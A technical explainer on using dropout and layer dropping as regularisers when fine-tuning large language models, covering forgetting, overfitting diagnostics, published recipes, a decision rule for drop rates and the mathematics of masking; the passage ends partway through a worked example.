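# Layer dropping and hidden-unit masking as regularisers when fine-tuning large language models

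## What is dropped, what is masked, and what fine-tuning can damage

At each training step, dropout (unit masking) sets randomly chosen hidden activations to zero, while stochastic depth (layer dropping) skips randomly chosen layers. Both are regularisers, meant to improve a network's results on new data even if it fits the training data less well. They were designed mainly for networks that start from random weights. Fine-tuning a large language model starts from pretrained weights, and the randomness might help to preserve the abilities the model already has or help to overwrite them.

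### The transformer layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers of much the same design. The model carries a vector of numbers for each token, the hidden vector, and every layer adds something to it. Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, write a layer as two steps, leaving out normalisation:

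$$Z = X + f_{\text{attn}}(X), \qquad X' = Z + f_{\text{ffn}}(Z)$$

The attention block $f_{\text{attn}}$ moves information between token positions, and the feed-forward block $f_{\text{ffn}}$ works on each position separately. Each block computes a correction, and the residual connection (the bare $X$ or $Z$ in the sum) adds the block's input back in. If both corrections are zero, $X' = X$, and the next layer still receives input of the right size and in roughly its usual form. Without residual connections, removing a layer would cut off the signal.

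Inside the feed-forward block the vector gets wider and then narrow again. Many current models use a gated version with three weight matrices, which *Probe and Skip* (2026), a paper on faster inference, labels "up", "gate" and "down":

$$f_{\text{ffn}}(z) = \big(\sigma(zW_{\text{gate}}) \odot zW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a non-linear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The width of the vector inside the large brackets is the intermediate dimension. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a hidden vector of 2,560 entries, an intermediate dimension of 9,728 and 36 layers, according to its published configuration file. The three matrices hold about 75 million weights per layer and 2.7 billion across all layers, roughly two thirds of the model's total. Unit masking can act on the 9,728 intermediate values or on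 the 2,560 values that leave a block.

### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and adapters

In pretraining, a developer trains all of a model's weights to predict the next token in a very large and broad body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller and narrower dataset. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as a move from the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as the model itself. The training objective is the log probability of each target token given the tokens before it, summed over the new dataset. That sum does not include the pretraining data, so a weight change that improves the new task can raise the objective even if it ruins an old one.

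The alternative is to freeze the pretrained weights and train a small number of added ones. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does this by writing a weight matrix as

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

with $W_0$ frozen. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either $d$ or $k$. For one of Qwen3-4B's feed-forward matrices, a rank of 16 would mean about 197,000 trainable numbers against 24.9 million frozen ones. Hu and colleagues start $A$ at random values and $B$ at zero, so that $BA$ is zero and the model begins fine-tuning exactly as pretraining left it. They reserve the word "adapter" for an older design, small extra layers inserted into the network, but current usage often covers LoRA as well.

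LoRA freezes the original weights $W_0$, but the model computes with the sum $W_0 + BA$, so a badly chosen $BA$ can damage an old ability just as a direct change to $W_0$ can. This damage can always be undone, because subtracting $BA$ restores the original weights.

### Thinner networks and shorter ones

Let $h$ be a vector of hidden activations and $p$ the drop rate. Unit masking replaces $h$ by

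$$\tilde h = m \odot h, \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p)$$

so that each entry independently survives with probability $1-p$ and otherwise becomes zero. (Current software usually also divides the survivors by $1-p$, to keep the average unchanged.)

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced hidden-unit masking to reduce a particular kind of overfitting. A large network can fit a small dataset in many ways, and in most of them a hidden unit's output is useful only because several other units correct its errors. These combinations fit the training examples but tend to fail on new ones. Masking a random half of the units on every training case prevents any unit from depending on particular others. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best earlier result for a plain feed-forward network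 without extra tricks was 160 errors on 10,000 test images. Masking half the hidden units and capping the size of each unit's incoming weights reduced this to about 130 errors, and also masking a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) compares co-adapted units to a conspiracy in which fifty people must all play their parts, which is less likely to succeed when conditions change than ten conspiracies of five.

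Layer dropping puts the random switch on a whole layer. With $f_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the hidden vector,

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + b_\ell\, f_\ell(x_\ell), \qquad b_\ell \sim \text{Bernoulli}(1-p_\ell)$$

When $b_\ell = 0$, the residual connection passes the layer's input on unchanged. The drop rate is indexed by layer because it may differ between layers. In the original papers, $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit or layer, whereas here it is the probability of dropping one.

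Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, trained residual networks with a hundred or more layers to classify images. In networks that deep, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing on its way back to the early layers, the features that early layers compute can fade on the way forward, and training takes weeks. To address these problems, they dropped layers during training and used the full network afterwards. They contrast this with unit masking by saying that their method makes a network "shorter instead of thinner". Their 110-layer network has 54 residual blocks, of which about 40 were active in an average training step. Layer dropping reduced its test error from 6.41% to 5.25% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On the much larger ImageNet collection there was no gain (21.98% error with layer dropping, 21.78% without). Unit masking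 did practically nothing for the same 110-layer network, which already used batch normalisation, which also has a regularising effect.

Although their motives differ, the two procedures have the same structure. Each training step draws a random sub-network, computes the loss on it and updates only the weights that took part. The sub-networks share weights, so an update to one changes many others. A network with $n$ maskable units contains $2^n$ thinned versions, and one with $L$ droppable layers contains $2^L$ shortened ones, which for Qwen3-4B's 36 layers is about 69 billion. Training samples only a tiny fraction of them. After training, the full network runs without random dropping or masking, which approximates the average of all the sub-networks with far less computation than running each one. Hinton and colleagues show that for a single hidden layer with a softmax output, which turns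 scores into probabilities, the full network's output exactly matches a geometric mean of the sub-networks' predictions (rescaled to sum to one). For deeper networks it is an approximation that works well in practice.

Dropping layers disturbs the network much more than masking hidden units at the same rate. Elhoushi and colleagues define the unit mask with a separate entry for every sequence, token position and hidden value, and the layer mask with a single entry per sequence. At a drop rate of 0.1 in a model shaped like Qwen3-4B, masking the intermediate vector removes about 970 of its 9,728 values at each position, with a different selection each time, and the rest still carry most of the signal. Dropping layers removes an average of 3.6 of the 36 layers for the whole sequence. The full 36-layer network, which is the one people use after training, runs in only about 2% of training draws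 (0.9 to the power 36).

The original reasons for unit masking and layer dropping apply only partly to a pretrained language model. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so the case for unit masking partly holds. The case for layer dropping is weaker, because a pretrained model has already been through the training that extreme depth made difficult. Developers have also largely given up dropout in pretraining. Elhoushi and colleagues note that GPT-3 still used it, that Google's PaLM applied it only in fine-tuning, and that the documentation of LLaMA-style models no longer mentions it. A model pretrained without dropout has not been trained to work with parts missing. The first fine-tuning steps with masking or layer dropping therefore change the pretrained weights both to fit the new task and to make the network tolerate the missing parts, a complication that does not arise when training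 starts from random weights.

### Forgetting

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks or data that later training causes, and retention is what remains. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measure it as the rise in loss on the old tasks between the start of fine-tuning and its last step $T$:

$$\text{forgetting} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_T) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)$$

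In one experiment, they taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors, using twenty questions and answers for each. Accuracy on held-out multiple-choice questions about these authors rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. The model also lost 19.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 9.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 7.3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The invented biographies don't contradict anything MMLU asks about, so the damage was a side effect of the weight changes.

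| Method (Qwen3-4B) | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Full fine-tuning, small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 points |

With the small learning rate, the model kept more of its old abilities mostly because it learned less. LoRA learned nearly as much as full fine-tuning and forgot nearly as much. But learning more doesn't always mean forgetting more. With a schedule that lowers the learning rate whenever the training loss is high, Prashant and colleagues reached 83.3% on the new facts with no average loss on the old benchmarks. Which abilities suffer also depends on the model. When they trained Meta's Llama-3-8B on the same data, it lost only 3.6 points on MMLU but 21.7 on IFEval, so a single benchmark can miss most of the harm.

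Losses can be far worse when the facts arrive one at a time. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a question-answering benchmark outside the training data, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. They attribute the difficulty to using the same trainable weights for every task, which makes an update for one task interfere with the others.

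### Two questions about the same randomness

Suppose a model knows $A$, and someone fine-tunes it on $B$ with unit masking or layer dropping. The randomness might protect $A$ during this run. It might also help the model retain $B$ when it is later fine-tuned on $C$. Papers on forgetting use the word "robust" for both effects, and readers can easily mistake evidence about $B$ for evidence about $A$.

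Researchers have started from opposite expectations about whether dropout protects $A$. Lin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list it among the methods that keep a model close to its starting weights. They do not test this, and the masking formula does not directly support it, because the formula does not use the pretrained weights as a reference point. Srivastava and colleagues initially worried that the noise "might wipe out the information in the pretrained weights". This happened when they fine-tuned at learning rates suited to a randomly initialised network. At smaller rates the information seemed to survive, and the fine-tuned networks generalised better than ones without dropout. In the 2012 experiments, a pretrained digit classifier made 118 errors after ordinary fine-tuning and 92 after fine-tuning with half its hidden units masked, again at a deliberately small learning rate.

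These results are encouraging but indirect, because the networks were small, their pretraining was nothing like next-token prediction on a broad corpus, and they were scored by their error on the new task. Lower error there suggests that useful features survived, but it does not show whether the network lost abilities that the new task did not need, which are the ones fine-tuning put at risk in Qwen3-4B. The dependence on the learning rate fits a bound that Prashant and colleagues prove for plain gradient descent, in which the leading term for forgetting at each step is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss. Masking and layer dropping tend to raise the training loss, which loosens the bound unless the learning rate is lowered. However, a looser upper bound does not imply more forgetting, and randomness could still reduce forgetting in practice.

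Testing how durable $B$ is requires another round of training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrained small language models on web text, trained them further on a target such as music, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. Models with almost the same loss on the music data after the second stage could differ clearly in how much of it they kept after the third, which a test at the end of the second stage would have missed. Dropout in the second stage improved the trade-off between keeping the target ability and learning the final task, beyond the gain from mixing some of the target data into pretraining. This result concerns $B$, but masking may still harm $A$, because it might make a new skill durable by spreading it over many units that $A$ may have been using.

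## Deciding whether a fine-tuning run needs dropout

Dropout has drawbacks even in a run that does not overfit. The masks add noise to every gradient, and each update optimises a thinned network rather than the full one used at inference. It therefore helps to check for overfitting before choosing a drop rate. This decision depends only on performance on the new task; dropout's effect on the model's earlier abilities needs separate evidence.

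### One pass and several passes

Write $\ell(\theta; x)$ for the loss on example $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $L(\theta)$ for the average loss on new examples from the same source. During a first pass through the data, the weights $\theta_t$ depend only on the examples up to $x_t$. The next example is new to them, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t; x_{t+1}) \mid \theta_t\big] = L(\theta_t)$$

The training loss on each fresh batch is thus an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. Unless the dataset contains duplicates, memorising an example does not help, because the example does not appear again.

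This equality fails on the second pass because the weights have already moved to fit $x$. The training loss can keep falling as the model memorises particular examples, even if it learns nothing that carries over to others. Pretraining on a huge corpus is close to a single pass, so the equality nearly holds there. It fails when a model with billions of weights is fine-tuned for several passes over a few thousand examples.

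### Reading the two losses

Overfitting shows up when someone holds back part of the data and compares the loss on it with the training loss. Here is an invented run with 5,000 training examples, 500 held-out ones and no dropout:

| Pass | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.29 | 0.99 |

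The loss is the average negative log probability of the correct token, so $e^{-\text{loss}}$ converts it to a typical probability. After the fourth pass, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.74 on text it has trained on and 0.28 on text it has not. A gap between training and validation is not by itself a reason to intervene. After the second pass the gap is already 0.28, but the validation loss is still falling, so the model is still learning things that carry over to new text. The gap becomes a problem in the third pass, when the validation loss starts to rise.

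One remedy is to stop after the second pass. Another is to repeat the run with a drop rate such as 0.1 and see whether the lowest validation loss falls below 1.08. The two runs should be compared at their lowest validation losses because dropout may delay the upturn without improving the best model. If training and validation loss had both ended near 1.1 and were still falling, the model would be underfitting, and dropout would probably make it worse.

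With dropout on, the logged training loss is computed with some units or layers dropped, so it is usually higher than the full network's training loss. This makes the gap between training and validation loss look smaller than it is. Computing both losses with dropout off and the same weights gives a fair comparison.

Real runs can look much like the invented one. For *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets at the AI company Baseten. With 5,000 examples, the validation loss of the two 8-billion-parameter models reached its minimum by about the second pass and then rose through the eighth on every task, by 40 to 120% on the harder ones. LoRA overfitted in the same way as full fine-tuning, even though it trains only a small share of the weights. Using 10,000 examples and half as many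 passes, which kept the total number of examples processed the same, lowered validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average.

The score on the customers' own evaluations, however, held steady or rose through all eight passes. The training data had been refined until it passed those same evaluations, so the scores may make long training look better than it is. But other researchers have also found that validation loss starts to worsen before task performance does. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch for 120 passes over the same 3 billion tokens. Its validation loss began to rise after about 28 passes, and its benchmark accuracy began to fall only after about 84. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar delay for models that learn by filling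 in masked text.

How much repetition is too much also depends on the task. In *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), a model that continued pretraining on a small mathematics corpus improved until about 50 passes and then declined sharply. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that when fine-tuning on long worked solutions for a fixed number of updates, many passes over a small set beat fewer passes over a larger one, even though the model memorised the small set. A rising validation loss is therefore a good reason to try dropout, but whether to keep it should depend on the task score.

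### Dropout in a single pass

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, measured how dropout affects models when no training example repeats. They pretrained BERT-base, an older kind of model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides, on 10 billion tokens of web text. They also pretrained the 160-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of next-token predictors, on the Pile, a public text collection. They applied dropout in both the attention and the feed-forward blocks, at rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The main comparisons were 0 against 0.1 for BERT and 0 against 0.3 for Pythia.

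Some Pythia runs used early dropout, which masks units for the first 35% of training and then stops. Zhuang Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2023 to reduce underfitting, arguing that dropout can stabilise the early part of training.

The models trained without any dropout did best on every measure:

- They had the lowest loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models scored higher on BLiMP, which covers 67 grammatical phenomena and tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability.
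- BERT scored higher on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, after fine-tuning.
- BERT was also marginally better on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Early dropout was worse than none. In a further test on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. The direction of these results is clear, but their size is hard to judge because Liu and colleagues plot the scores as curves and give no numbers in the text.

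The advice in the paper's title does not extend to fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues used dropout when they fine-tuned BERT, at 0.1 for two passes over SQuAD and 0.15 for three passes over MNLI, and they give the repeated passes as the reason for the SQuAD setting. They did not test fine-tuning without dropout. BERT pretrained without dropout performed better after fine-tuning than BERT pretrained with it, even though fine-tuning introduced dropout for the first time. At these low rates, any harm from the sudden change was therefore smaller than the benefit of pretraining without dropout.

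They also tested how easily someone could change a fact stored in BERT. For each relation, such as a person's birthplace, they shuffled the answers among the subjects and taught the model the new pairings. They then tested it on phrasings that the edit had not used. They tried two methods:

- MEND trains a small auxiliary network that converts an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a narrow weight change, with a penalty for disturbing unrelated facts. Given enough pretraining, edits succeeded more often in the model without dropout, a statistically significant difference across five random seeds.
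- ReFT leaves the weights alone and learns a small correction to the hidden vectors at a few layers and token positions. Here dropout in pretraining made no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so a narrow weight change misses some of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not look for the copies directly, and the ReFT result does not support it. For someone choosing a fine-tuning setting, the editing tests matter less than the finding that dropout made models worse in single-pass training.

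### When the data repeat

The picture changes once training returns to the same text. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat*, gave T5, Google's text-to-text model, the same amount of computation on either a large corpus or a small, repeated one. They scored each model by how often it correctly predicted masked-out tokens in new text:

| Pretraining data (T5, Base size) | No dropout | With dropout |
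|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens, once | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| 134 million tokens, 256 times | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered the score by 0.9 points on fresh data and raised it by 1.2 on repeated data, less than half of the loss from repetition. Adding layer dropping moved the score only to 63.0%. Larger models needed more masking. At 2.8 billion parameters, a rate of 0.1 no longer prevented accuracy from falling late in training, and the best rates were 0.2 and 0.3. Xue and colleagues also tried switching dropout on only after the first 6% of training. That model learned faster at the start and finished about as good as one trained with dropout throughout, which fits the idea that dropout is useful only once repetition has begun to do harm.

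*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms the reversal by training ordinary transformers and mixture-of-experts models. In the latter, each feed-forward block consists of many smaller "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. High drop rates hurt both kinds of model when data repeated little and helped both when it repeated a lot. Without dropout, the ordinary models began to get worse at about 8 passes over the data and the mixture-of-experts models at about 4. The relevant measure of model size was the total number of parameters, including experts that a given token never uses. No regulariser fully made up for the missing data.

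The effect of masking also depends on where it happens. Gao and colleagues masked the intermediate values of the feed-forward blocks at a rate of 0.1 and raised the average score on six benchmarks from 46.8% to 51.3%. Nearly half of that gain came from one test, LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. The same rate in the attention blocks stopped the validation loss from rising but brought no significant gain on benchmarks. A rate of 0.3 also worked well in the feed-forward blocks, but 0.5 was too high.

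Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is an alternative to dropout. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that large models trained on repeated data did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, kept dropout at 0.1 throughout and still cut the validation loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42, mainly by raising weight decay. Dropout at that rate was clearly not enough by itself. Jha and colleagues saw almost no effect from weight decay, but they tested values only up to 0.4, and the best value for the 257-million-parameter model in Xu's experiments was 1.6. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay makes a single pass over the data worse at every compute budget,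 so it has the same drawback as dropout when data are plentiful.

These amounts of weight decay are not suitable for full fine-tuning. The usual optimiser, AdamW, multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay. With $\eta = 3\times10^{-5}$ and $\lambda = 3.2$, 625 steps would shrink all the pretrained weights by about 6%, whether or not this helped with the new task.

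All these experiments trained models from scratch, often for dozens or hundreds of passes over the data. They give good reason to expect dropout to become more useful with more passes, but they cannot show how many passes it takes for dropout to help in fine-tuning.

### Tests in fine-tuning itself

In *ALLoRA*, Huang and Balestriero (2024) ran the closest direct test. They fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B with LoRA to identify people's occupations from short texts, training for up to ten passes over the data at several drop rates, with three runs at each rate. After a few passes, the models without dropout were the most accurate. By the end, they had overfitted and the models with high drop rates were ahead. The same reversal occurs in pretraining, and here it happened within a range of passes that people use for fine-tuning.

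They offer two reasons why dropout does badly in short runs. The first is that its benefit as a regulariser exists only on average over many random masks. If $\mathcal{L}_n$ is the loss under the $n$-th mask, with the weights held fixed, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}_n - \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]\right| \le \frac{\text{Std}(\mathcal{L})}{\sqrt{N}}$$

After 100 masks, the average may still be off by a tenth of the standard deviation, and after 10,000, by a hundredth. By this argument, the noise outweighs the benefit in short runs. But the bound can't be used to determine how long a run must be for the benefit to outweigh the noise, because in real training the weights change between masks.

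The second reason is specific to LoRA. Its matrix $B$ starts at zero and must grow before the adapter has any effect, and dropout hinders that growth. In a small image-classification experiment, changing the drop rate altered the final size of $B$ by more than 500%, but the final size of $A$ by only about 30%.

These effects nearly vanish at the low rates common in practice. Huang and Balestriero ran their own variant of LoRA with and without a drop rate of 0.05. Across nine pairings of small models and classification datasets, each trained for two passes, the average difference was 0.06 percentage points in favour of no dropout. They also trained Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters for three passes and evaluated them on eight common-sense tests. Dropout was ahead in three of the six comparisons and behind in three, never by more than 0.4 points. They were promoting a method that does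 without dropout, but their results suggest that a rate of 0.05 makes little difference either way.

### What published recipes set

Pretraining has moved away from dropout, which fits these results. According to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1. Accounts of GPT-3 conflict. Xue and colleagues list it among the large models without dropout, but Elhoushi and colleagues do not. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model for science, is a clearer exception. Its developers trained it with dropout for four passes over their data and saw no overfitting, and Xue and colleagues suspect that dropout was part of the reason.

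Dropout stayed in use longer in fine-tuning than in pretraining, as with PaLM. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), reports that updating all the weights in fine-tuning worked better than updating only some of them. Updating all the weights leaves the whole network free to fit a small dataset.

Overfitting is worse in a mixture of experts, which has many more weights for the same amount of computation. *Switch Transformers* (2021) describes expert dropout, which uses a higher drop rate inside the experts than in the rest of the network. A rate of 0.4 on the experts' intermediate values and 0.1 elsewhere worked best on four smaller tasks. Raising the rate everywhere made fine-tuned models worse. Experts may tolerate heavier masking because the router sends each one only some of the tokens, so it sees less varied data than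 an ordinary feed-forward block would.

Widely copied advice on dropout for adapters comes from QLoRA, a 2023 method for fine-tuning compressed models. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) reports that QLoRA's suggested rate is 0.1 for models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and 0.05 for those with 33 or 65 billion. Xue and colleagues found the opposite in pretraining, where larger models needed more dropout. The brainwave researchers extended QLoRA's pattern to a smaller model, using a rate of 0.5 on a brain-signal model with 5.8 million parameters. Dropout matched or improved its accuracy, but a result from such a small model in another field is weak evidence for language models.

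The Baseten study is unusually thorough for a recent guide to post-training, but it does not vary dropout. O'Neill and colleagues recommend a LoRA rank of 64, a learning rate of 0.001 for LoRA and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, and around two passes over the data. With so few passes, dropout has little overfitting to correct. When a recipe gives no drop rate, the software's default applies, and anyone copying the recipe should look it up.

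### A decision rule

The number of passes over the data is a better guide to whether a run needs dropout than the size of the dataset. In the Baseten experiments, going from 5,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss, but the best number of passes stayed at about two. Dataset size matters mostly because people are tempted to make many passes over a small dataset.

| Fine-tuning run | Drop rate to start from | Evidence |
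|---|---|---|
| One pass, full or adapter | 0 | Pretraining up to 1.4 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) |
| Two or three passes, adapter | 0; a rate of 0.05 makes little difference | Fine-tuning up to 8 billion parameters (Huang and Balestriero) |
| Two or three passes, full | 0; try 0.1 if validation loss turns up | Indirect, from pretraining on repeated data |
| Four or more passes, full or adapter | Compare 0 with 0.1; go to 0.2 or 0.3 only if 0.1 still overfits | One LoRA experiment at 0.5 billion parameters, plus pretraining |
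| Several passes, full, mixture of experts | 0.1 outside the experts, up to 0.4 inside | Fine-tuning (*Switch Transformers*) |

The row for two or three passes of full fine-tuning has the weakest support, and such runs are very common. For them, a small trial on the actual task is a better guide than any published dropout rate.

With a few thousand examples or fewer, it makes sense to look for more data and try stopping training earlier before adding dropout, since fresh examples reduced the loss more reliably than any regulariser in these studies. If more data isn't available and the task score keeps improving over many passes, dropout is worth testing by running the same data and number of passes with and without it, tuning the learning rate for each, and comparing the best checkpoints on the task score over at least three random seeds. At low dropout rates, the scores often differ by well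 under one point, which can easily happen by chance in a single pair of runs. If there is no clear difference, leaving dropout off is the simpler choice.

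## Masking hidden units: the procedure and what it penalises

The effect of a drop rate of 0.1 in fine-tuning depends on which values the mask covers and how many tokens share the mask. The clearest case is masking the intermediate vector of a gated feed-forward block, which gave Gao and colleagues their largest gains in pretraining.

### From the intermediate vector to the output

Let $z$ be the hidden vector that enters the block for one token. A masked forward pass has four steps:

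1. Compute the intermediate vector $h$ from $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ as usual.
2. Draw a random mask $m$ of the same length at drop rate $p$.
3. Apply inverse scaling, $\tilde h = m \odot h/(1-p)$.
4. Project down and add the residual, $z + \tilde h W_{\text{down}}$.

Outside training, the model skips steps 2 and 3. Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.linears*, part of its MaxText library for training language models, applies the mask at the same point, after the elementwise product and before the output projection.

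Inverse scaling preserves each activation's average value. At $p = 0.1$, an activation of 2 becomes 2.22 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages 2. Without the scaling, the block's output would average only 90% of its normal size during training, so $W_{\text{down}}$ would tend to grow to compensate and would then be too large for the full network. Srivastava and colleagues originally shrank the weights after training instead, and they note that the two methods are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are scaled to match. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so inverse scaling is the natural choice.

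Each masked activation matches its full-network value on average but varies between passes, with a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}h_j^2$. The penalty derived below comes from this variance.

### Which weights get no gradient

Unit $j$ of the intermediate vector depends on column $j$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and column $j$ of $W_{\text{up}}$, and it acts on the output through row $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. Write $\delta$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output at this token. The chain rule gives

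$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{\text{down}}[j,:]} = \tilde h_j\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_j} = \frac{m_j}{1-p}\; W_{\text{down}}[j,:]\cdot\delta$$

If $m_j = 0$, both expressions are zero, so this token contributes nothing to the gradient for that row or the two columns. In Qwen3-4B, the row and columns contain 7,680 weights in total for each masked unit.

Masking a unit does not reliably protect its pretrained weights. The unit's row and columns get no gradient at a step where it is masked, but AdamW usually changes them anyway, because it moves weights along a running average of past gradients and also applies weight decay.

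Srivastava and colleagues found that networks with dropout typically took two to three times as long to train because of the gradient noise, and they advised raising the learning rate to 10 to 100 times the best value without dropout. This advice applies only to networks that start from random weights. In their speech-recognition experiments, they used a learning rate of 0.1 for such networks but needed about 0.01 to fine-tune a pretrained network with dropout.

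### One mask per token or one per batch

Elhoushi and colleagues define masking with a separate mask for every token. At $p = 0.1$, each unit is therefore kept for about 3,700 tokens in a batch of 4,096. Practically every unit's weights get a gradient at every step, and much of the noise from masking averages out across the batch.

At the other extreme, the whole batch shares one mask. The same units are then missing for every token, so in Qwen3-4B roughly 7.5 million weights per layer get no gradient at that step. The step trains a narrower sub-network, with an intermediate dimension of about 8,755 instead of 9,728, and the next step trains a different one. (Always keeping the first units in a fixed order would instead train nested width slices, which are smaller models inside the larger one.)

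MaxText's code lies between these extremes. It draws a separate mask for each sequence and applies it to every token in that sequence. If a batch holds only one sequence, as can happen when memory is limited, this is the same as a batch-wide mask.

Sharing a mask between sequences makes the gradient noisier but leaves the expected loss unchanged, because the loss on a sequence depends only on that sequence's own mask. Sharing a mask between the tokens of one sequence does change the expected loss. A shared mask removes a unit at every position, whereas with a separate mask for each token, the attention blocks may recover from other positions some of what the missing unit would have supplied. A rate of 0.1 is therefore probably a stronger disturbance when applied per sequence than per token, and a rate that works for one may not suit the other.

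### Other places for a mask

| Where the mask acts | What a single zero removes |
|---|---|
| Embeddings | One entry of a token's input vector, before the first layer |
| Attention weights, after the softmax | One token's access to one position, in one attention head |
| Intermediate vector | One feed-forward unit |
| Block output, before the residual addition | One entry of the correction that the block adds |

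Embedding masks remove entries from the signal that every later layer builds on, and no residual connection carries those entries around the mask. A mask on a block's output is milder because the residual connection still delivers the block's input intact. Masking the entire output would skip the block, which is layer dropping applied to half a layer. The attention weights that a token gives to the available positions normally sum to one, but after masking and inverse scaling they do so only on average.

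Two recipes with the same drop rate can therefore mask different parts of a model. *Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) reports that the original recipe for fine-tuning BERT used a rate of 0.1 almost everywhere except on the intermediate vectors of the feed-forward blocks, which is where MaxText applies dropout. *Dropout-GRPO* (Jung, 2026) notes that many current implementations of language models offer only a few places to switch dropout on. Masking the intermediate vector may therefore require changing the model's code. Adapter libraries have a separate setting for dropout inside the adapter, which leaves the pretrained path unmasked.

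### The penalty for a linear output

Suppose a model predicts a single number as a weighted sum of hidden activations, $\hat y = \sum_i w_i h_i$, and the loss is the squared error $(y - \hat y)^2$. With masking and inverse scaling, the prediction becomes

$$\tilde y = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{m_i}{1-p}\,h_i$$

Its average over masks is $\hat y$. Each factor $m_i/(1-p)$ has variance $p/(1-p)$ and the mask entries are independent, so

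$$\text{Var}(\tilde y) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

The expected squared error of any random prediction is the squared error of its average plus its variance. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\tilde y)^2\big] = (y-\hat y)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i h_i)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss without masking. The second is a penalty, and it does not depend on the correct answer $y$.

Take $h = (2, 1)$, $w = (0.5, 1)$ and $p = 0.1$. Each unit contributes 1 to the prediction, so $\hat y = 2$ and the penalty is $\frac{0.1}{0.9}(1^2 + 1^2) \approx 0.22$. Going through all the masks gives the same answer. If the correct answer is also 2, the ordinary loss is zero and the possible outcomes are:

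| Units kept | Probability | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 2.22 | 0.05 |
| Only one | 0.18 | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0 | 4.00 |

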